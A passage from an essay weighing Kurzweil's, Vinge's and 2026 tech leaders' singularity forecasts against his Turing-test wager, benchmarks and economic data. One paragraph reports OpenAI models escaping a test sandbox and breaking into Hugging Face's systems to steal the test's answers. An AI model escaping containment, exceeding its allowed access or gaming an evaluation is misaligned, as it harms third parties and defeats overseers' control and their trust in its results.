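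The economic forecast failed for a different reason. Kurzweil says that information technology keeps progressing through recessions, and it did progress through that one, but this gives no reason to think that recessions will stop.

Nearly all his errors put the date too early. The best-known exception is a prediction in a 1990 book that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, which Deep Blue did in 1997. Some readers have suggested correcting his dates by a fixed rule. If his predictions come true ten years late, human-level AI should arrive in 2039 and the singularity in 2055. If they take twice as long as he expects, counting from the books in which he gave the dates, the years are 2059 and 2085. His record doesn't favour either rule, because the errors vary so much by subject. Fast computers came a few years late, translating phones came about ten years late, and convincing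 artificial touch still hasn't arrived.

### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with people and with a machine. The machine passes if the judges can't reliably tell it from a person. According to *Bet 1*, the $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

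Turing left many details open, including how long the judges should have, so the two men agreed on rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, or 24 hours in all. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people. Even a machine that nobody could distinguish from a person would have only a somewhat better than even chance of meeting this ranking requirement in any one trial. A session has at least three trials, but the rules leave open how many the computer must pass.

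Kapor argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002) that a good judge could expose a computer by asking about experiences that require a body, senses and feelings. He could imagine a machine winning *Jeopardy!*, as Watson did nine years later, because the quiz relies on stored facts. But he thought a computer could not learn most knowledge of physical and emotional life from books, because people can't put it fully into words. Kurzweil replied in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual.

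Large language models have weakened Kapor's argument, even though they have no bodies. They learned mainly from text, yet they can write convincingly about hunger or grief. People have evidently written enough about such experiences for a program to imitate someone who has had them. This doesn't show that the program has feelings, but the wager is only about imitation.

The best evidence comes from a University of California San Diego study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it over the real human 73 percent of the time. Without the character, they picked it only 36 percent of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human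 Than Real Humans*.

The researchers later repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). GPT-5 won 59 percent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, which was tested both times, won 56 percent in each version, so tripling the length of the conversations made no visible difference to how often it fooled people.

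Kapor and Kurzweil's test would still be harder. Each judge would have two hours with every candidate, and the committee running the test could choose judges who know how language models fail. The judges in the San Diego experiments were students and paid online participants, and many of them made small talk. A model that can sustain a character for fifteen minutes may contradict itself in the second hour. But the models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

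Nobody appears to have held a test under the wager's rules by December 2026, and neither Kurzweil nor Kapor has publicly conceded. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, must hold a final test in 2029, and only a test under the wager's rules counts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) stood at 85 percent in Kurzweil's favour in October 2025. His chance of winning was 60 percent in July 2025 on the prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. Kurzweil is probably the favourite, though the outcome could depend on the choice of judges.

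He has been stricter about this prediction than about many of those for 2009. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil published his own disappointing conversation with it and did not claim that his prediction had come true, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected many more doubtful claims before a program really passed.

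Yet Kurzweil has also prepared a defence in case he loses. In a film he was making in 2010, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He argued that Kapor would then win the money but that his own vision of the future would be "essentially correct", since Kapor seemed to think it was off by centuries. This is a reasonable way to compare the two men's views but a less reasonable way to score a date, because a forecaster who allows himself extra years only after missing can hardly ever be wrong.

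Winning the bet would not prove that human-level AI had arrived. In the San Diego experiments, judges tended to take typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so a machine does better if it hides some of what it can do. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, says people still disagree about whether language models have passed and whether passing is a sign of intelligence. Kurzweil's own definition of human-level AI requires much more than winning the bet. In RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026), he describes it as a computer that can do everything a person can, including any job. He could therefore win the bet in 2029 even if robots still could not do a plumber's work.

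### Nanobots and the date of 2045

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (June 2024) keeps both 2029 and 2045. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, he expects convincing digital copies of particular people towards the end of the 2020s, then brain interfaces and tiny robots called nanobots in the 2030s. The nanobots would enter the brain through its capillaries and link the cortex to computers in the cloud. RIA Novosti reported that in March 2026 Kurzweil dated the first nanobots to the early 2030s and still described his predictions as 86 percent accurate.

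Kurzweil is, if anything, more confident about AI than before. La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* reports that he now thinks 2029 may be too cautious a date for human-level AI. His confidence is understandable. He gave the date in 1999, and he recalls that experts at a Stanford conference called to discuss it thought such machines would take a hundred years. If human-level AI arrives even in the mid-2030s, he will have been much closer than they were.

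But this success would support 2045 only to the extent that both predictions depend on the same forces. His calculation of 2045 in the 2005 book was about the total amount of computing, so a good record on computing is relevant to it. In the 2024 book the singularity is a merger, which also needs a safe device that can communicate with very large numbers of brain cells. Nobody has built a nanobot that can do this, and Kurzweil's date for the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology, 2025, has passed.

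Kurzweil applies his law only to information technologies. In 2010 he noted that razors had gone from one blade to two and then to four, but said nobody should expect the number to keep doubling, because a razor isn't an information technology. He did apply the law to medicine, arguing that it would improve exponentially once scientists could read genes and test treatments on computers. His forecast for nanobots in the brain depends on the same argument, since they would be both machines and medical treatments.

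Kurzweil's predictions about medicine provide a long test of that argument. According to La Nación, he now expects medical progress to be adding a year to life expectancy every year by 2029, rather than by about 2010 as he once predicted, and estimates the present gain at about four months a year. American life expectancy was 78.7 years in 2010 and 79.0 in 2024, a gain of about four months in fourteen years, although the pandemic and drug overdoses held it down for part of that time. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, but he has postponed this medical turning point by almost two decades.

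Even if AI designed the nanobots, developers would still have to test them in animals, then in patients, and then in healthy people, who have the least reason to accept a risk. In 2004 surgeons implanted an early brain interface, BrainGate, in a paralysed man, and twenty years later such devices were still in trials with small numbers of patients. For healthy people to have nanobots in their brains in the early 2030s, developers would have to go from no working device to ordinary use in less than ten years.

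## The claims of 2026 that the singularity has begun

In 2026 several technology company leaders announced that the singularity had already begun, while Kurzweil kept to 2045. If the leaders were right, his date was almost twenty years too late and Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 was correct. But they used the word in different ways, and most were describing something milder than the event earlier forecasters had tried to date.

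### Who said it, and on what evidence

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to saying that the singularity had begun when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". His evidence was that scientists reported being two or three times as productive with AI as before, and that people could use AI to speed up AI research. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" (a system repeatedly improving itself), but said it was different from an AI rewriting its own code without people. He also described progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Such a curve has no special point, so it gives no reason to date the takeoff to 2025 rather than 2015.

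Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, made the claim repeatedly in 2026. In January he said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", a remark LaPresse (2026) reported along with the closing of a $20 billion funding round for xAI. At the end of that month he was more cautious, calling Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). On 22 July he posted "We are in the Singularity" in response to a message about recent AI advances. Musk had earlier predicted human-level AI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

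Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, made a more modest claim when he closed Google's product presentation on 19 May with the words "We're at the foothills of the singularity". *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he said this because AI agents and coding tools had begun to work properly and parts of science and mathematics were speeding up. Hassabis soon admitted in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that his terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he had chosen them because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. He still expected human-level AI in about 2030, or possibly 2029. At a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) event, he said that ten years later people would recognise this period as the foothills.

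Altman, whose company exists to build superintelligent AI, dropped his earlier caution on 25 July. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he told the *Relentless* podcast. "This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman contrasted the present with a decade earlier, when he and his colleagues had not expected to see superintelligent AI themselves.

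Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, dated the start of the singularity to 1 January 2026. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison recalls opening an event by declaring it "day 119 of the singularity". On 19 August Stripe (2026) told investors that its leaders had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". They meant a large change in long-run trends, above all in the number of new firms. Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that the number of companies incorporating through Stripe more than doubled, and that the typical new customer earned 50 percent more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage.

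In the letter to investors, Stripe also announced that it was buying OpenRouter, which directs customers' requests to different AI models. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports a price of more than $8 billion. An acquisition of that size is easier to justify if the world entered a new era in January. A columnist at FT Alphaville complained of "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty".

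Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok on 17 October. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) said there was now "convincing evidence" that the singularity had begun that year. He cited AI's contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, trials of drugs largely designed by AI, and steep rises in test scores. He later defined the singularity, in *Import AI 480*, as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results.

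Anthropic sells some of the systems Clark cited, and it first sold shares to the public a month after the lecture. Clark urged governments to build laboratories, robots and power supplies for AI to use, which would enlarge his company's market. But he also asked for restraint and binding rules, which could cost Anthropic a good deal, so commercial interest can't explain the whole lecture.

### The replies

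Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered Altman and Musk within days in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He objected that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had said what they meant by "singularity". That was a little unfair to Hassabis, who had told Albergotti that to him the word meant "the era that we're in", though nobody could ever show that definition to be false. Marcus then tried several older definitions, found that the present met none of them, and thought "foothills" was a safer term.

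Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the claim. In June, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. According to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Russell reasoned that someone who expected this only in 2028 could hardly think that machines were already improving themselves without help. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who studies AI risk, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

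Bostrom compared the situation to falling into a black hole, where the traveller notices nothing special when crossing the point of no return. He saw only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, because current systems do not keep learning from their work. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he likened them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) also objects that AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

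Much of the July argument was about a break-in by OpenAI's models. During a test of hacking skills, the models escaped from a closed environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attacker. James Barrat, a writer on AI risk, took the break-in as proof that AI had "slipped from our control" and agreed with Altman.

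Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group replied that the models had not set their own goals, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. The first point matters less, since neither Good nor Vinge required a superhuman machine to choose its own goals. The ability to shut the models down is better evidence against a loss of control. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the attack on poor security and described it as tedious automation of known methods. Human hackers have broken into companies for decades, so a machine that does so doesn't necessarily exceed human ability.

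Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, also told Live Science that people on an exponential curve always feel they have reached a critical point. Altman had used the same image a year earlier to reassure his readers, but Seth's point also counts against Altman's later statement that "this is the moment". The objection does not apply to the Collisons because they claimed that the trend itself had changed, which other people can check.

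### A machine beyond any human?

For some kinds of work, the answer is now close to yes. Physicists set fifty unpublished problems for a test called TheoPhysEval. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first got a percentage score in the high eighties, and its responses firmly rejected some of the official answers. The physicists rechecked their calculations, found mistakes, and raised its score to 49 out of 50. Suvrat Raju, one of the physicists, said he knew of nobody who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI.

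The mathematical results are even stronger evidence, because no one knew the answers in advance. In July a mathematician working with Anthropic's Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems. The start-up Physical Superintelligence then used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The conjecture had been open since 2008, and the system completed the proof on the third day of its run.

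The results of other tests are different. The table combines scores that Clark and Live Science report with a later result from ARC Prize, which runs the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3.

| Test | Best AI score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | 94 percent | 2 percent in November 2024 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in many subjects | 68 percent | 8 percent in January 2025 |
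| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar puzzles that require new skills | 70 percent, or 100 percent with a set-up adapted to the model | Close to 100 percent for people |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense, what a picture or video implies | 54 percent | 93 percent for people |
| Realtime-Bench, games and web tasks against the clock | 36 percent | 70 to 80 percent with the clock paused |

Many of the questions on which AI trails people are easy, such as whether another book would fit on a shelf. Marcus lists ten harder tasks, taken from a bet about the future of AI, including writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery. By his count in July, AI could do no more than two. The mathematics of the autumn might raise that number, but not to ten.

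No publicly known system was a superhuman intelligence in December 2026, because none excelled at practically all intellectual work. Clark told an IMF panel that his children's toys were more strictly regulated than "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job", according to KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026). Yet he had recently reported the picture test in his own newsletter. The companies may have internal systems well ahead of the public ones, but they have not shown outsiders one that excels at everything.

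### Has the future become unpredictable?

Clark's definition concerns whether people can understand discoveries that machines have already made, while Vinge was more concerned with whether people could foresee what would come next. Machines' discoveries have clearly become harder to understand. Mathematicians told Kahn that working through OpenAI's papers would take months or perhaps years. Yampolskiy told Popular Science that in AI research, too, "you no longer know what the state of the art is". Live Science's article gave 30 percent as the best score on ARC-AGI-3 in late July, and by November that figure was badly out of date.

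But a large backlog is not necessarily beyond human understanding. If each of the 722 papers took a specialist a month to understand, one person would need about sixty years to get through them all, while 722 people would need a month. Mathematics has tens of thousands of researchers, though only a handful may know any given problem well. Mathematicians would find it much harder to catch up if releases of that size came every few weeks and each relied on results that nobody had yet understood.

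Prediction in Vinge's sense has become harder but not impossible. *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, which its authors found was about two thirds of that in their scenario, but this is an ordinary forecasting error. The people who declared the singularity also keep making forecasts, which would not be worth making if the future had become unpredictable. Clark gives a date for self-improving AI, Hassabis gives one for human-level AI, and the Collisons told investors how many Stripe products would each bring in over $100 million by the end of the year.

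### Have people merged with machines?

People have not merged with AI in the way Kurzweil described in 2024, because nobody has a link between their cortex and the cloud. Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly", but he mentioned fast brain interfaces only as something that might follow a major breakthrough in materials by about 2035.

Kurzweil, who advises the brain-interface developer Subsense, now sometimes describes the merger more loosely. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that people have already put language and purpose into a machine, and that this is "a way of us expanding who we are". By that definition, using a chatbot counts as beginning to merge with a machine, but writing a note to remember something would count as beginning to merge with the note. His forecast for 2045 should be judged by the stricter definition, in which machines extend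 the brain itself.

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises a different problem. After enough changes, she argues, "the person who remains may not even be you". If she is right, a successful merger might replace people rather than improve them. Scorers could then agree about the technology but disagree about whether humans had merged with it.

### Has growth become explosive?

The clearest evidence on whether the singularity has begun is economic. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before. This is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. At that rate, output per hour would double in about 33 years.

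Stripe's figures are consistent with this. An analysis that Kahn cites found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025 but almost no change in the formation of larger ones. AI may be making it easier to start a business without yet adding much to what the country produces. The Collisons also acknowledged that firms on Stripe grow faster than the economy partly because innovative firms are more likely to choose Stripe.

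Clark's own scenario is surprisingly mild. He said that if AI learns to do a broad range of tasks by itself and spreads quickly, American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from about $31 trillion in 2025. That would take growth of between 7 and 8 percent a year. At that rate the economy would double in about ten years, whereas in Hanson's next mode of growth it would double every week or two.

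Some quantities within the AI industry are growing explosively in the everyday sense. OpenRouter's traffic grew by 9 percent a week in 2026, according to Stripe, or doubled every eight weeks. Shivam cites METR's measurements of the length of coding task that AI completes at least half the time, which rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026, doubling about every three months. Both trends are exponential, so neither reaches infinity in any particular year.

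The gaps between Anthropic's leading models briefly shrank in a pattern that implies a date for a singularity, from 444 days to 186 to 73. Under the rule used for lists of turning points, infinitely many models should have appeared within about seven weeks of the end of the 73-day gap. Instead, the average gap in 2026 settled at about 60 days.

### How far AI does its own research

Slow productivity growth doesn't rule out an explosion that has started inside the laboratories and not yet reached the wider economy. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence on this, which Shivam summarises. Its model Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its main software. In a test of speeding up code that trains AI models, Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average, compared with about four times for a skilled person. In a research project on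 AI safety, a group of Claude agents achieved 97 percent of the possible improvement, compared with the 23 percent that two human researchers had achieved in about a week.

These large advantages were on tasks that people had chosen and knew how to score. In the safety project, humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic concluded that its models were still much worse at choosing their own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

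Part of that gap may be closing. Clark describes TasteVal, a test in which models design experiments on eight problems in AI development and interpret the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed experts from leading laboratories at about a thirtieth of the cost. Scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, much faster than before. However, the models still don't choose the problems, and with only eight problems, the size of the best model's lead is very uncertain.

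Researchers are also using AI far more. In a chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduces, the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. The chart does not show how much faster the research goes.

Hassabis calls the present stage "soft self-improvement", because the agents make human engineers more productive but do not get better on their own. Clark says the singularity has begun, but he thinks that full self-improvement will probably become possible in 2027, a year earlier than he used to expect. In Good's account, full self-improvement would set off the singularity, so by that standard Clark's forecast implies that it has not begun.

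### Vinge's window to 2030

Vinge's thirty-year forecast failed in 2023, but he also gave a window that runs to the end of 2030. The 2026 declarations don't show that this second forecast has come true, because the event he predicted was the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Clark quoted Vinge on the rapid progress that such intelligence would drive, but Clark's own definition requires only the rapid progress.

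A clear success would be a system that outdoes the best specialists in nearly every intellectual field, including at choosing which problems to work on. A clear failure would be a world in which AI is still very good at some things and poor at others, and people direct the research. The table adds outcomes between these two, scored by Vinge's 1993 wording and by the stricter wording of his 2010 notes.

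| Position at the end of 2030 | 1993 wording | 2010 wording |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses the best people at all intellectual and creative work | Hit | Hit |
| AI surpasses every scientist and programmer, but not every novelist | Probably a hit | Miss |
| People directing thousands of AI agents do what neither could do alone | Disputed | Probably a miss |
| AI equals people but does not surpass them | Miss | Miss |
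| Civilisation has collapsed | Miss | Not counted |

Scorers are perhaps most likely to disagree about the third outcome. Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence combine people with computers, and Clark expects scientists to supervise hundreds or thousands of AI experts within a few years. One scorer could reasonably call such a group a superhuman intelligence, while another could call it a laboratory with a large staff.

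Scorers could also disagree about speed. Live Science quotes Vinge as expecting the change to come "faster than any technical revolution seen so far". If a superhuman system appeared in 2029 and the economy kept growing at 3 percent, the intelligence he forecast would have arrived without the upheaval. His dates were for the intelligence, so the forecast should probably count as correct despite the missing upheaval.

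If human-level AI arrives in 2030, as Hassabis forecasts, it would have to become superhuman within months for Vinge's forecast to hold. This is possible if machines do most of the research by then, but most of the specialists whom Müller and Bostrom surveyed expected the step to take longer than two years. If Clark is right about 2027, there would be about three years for this step.

Scorers could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on a list of tasks now, before anyone knows which ones will be difficult for AI. Marcus's ten would be a reasonable start. Passing the Turing test in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor would not be enough, since a machine can imitate an ordinary person without surpassing an exceptional one. Scorers will also need to wait before judging a forecast, because two of the autumn's most striking mathematical results came from models that the public could not use. If a company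 had a superhuman system in December 2030 but revealed it only the following year, Vinge's forecast would still have been right.
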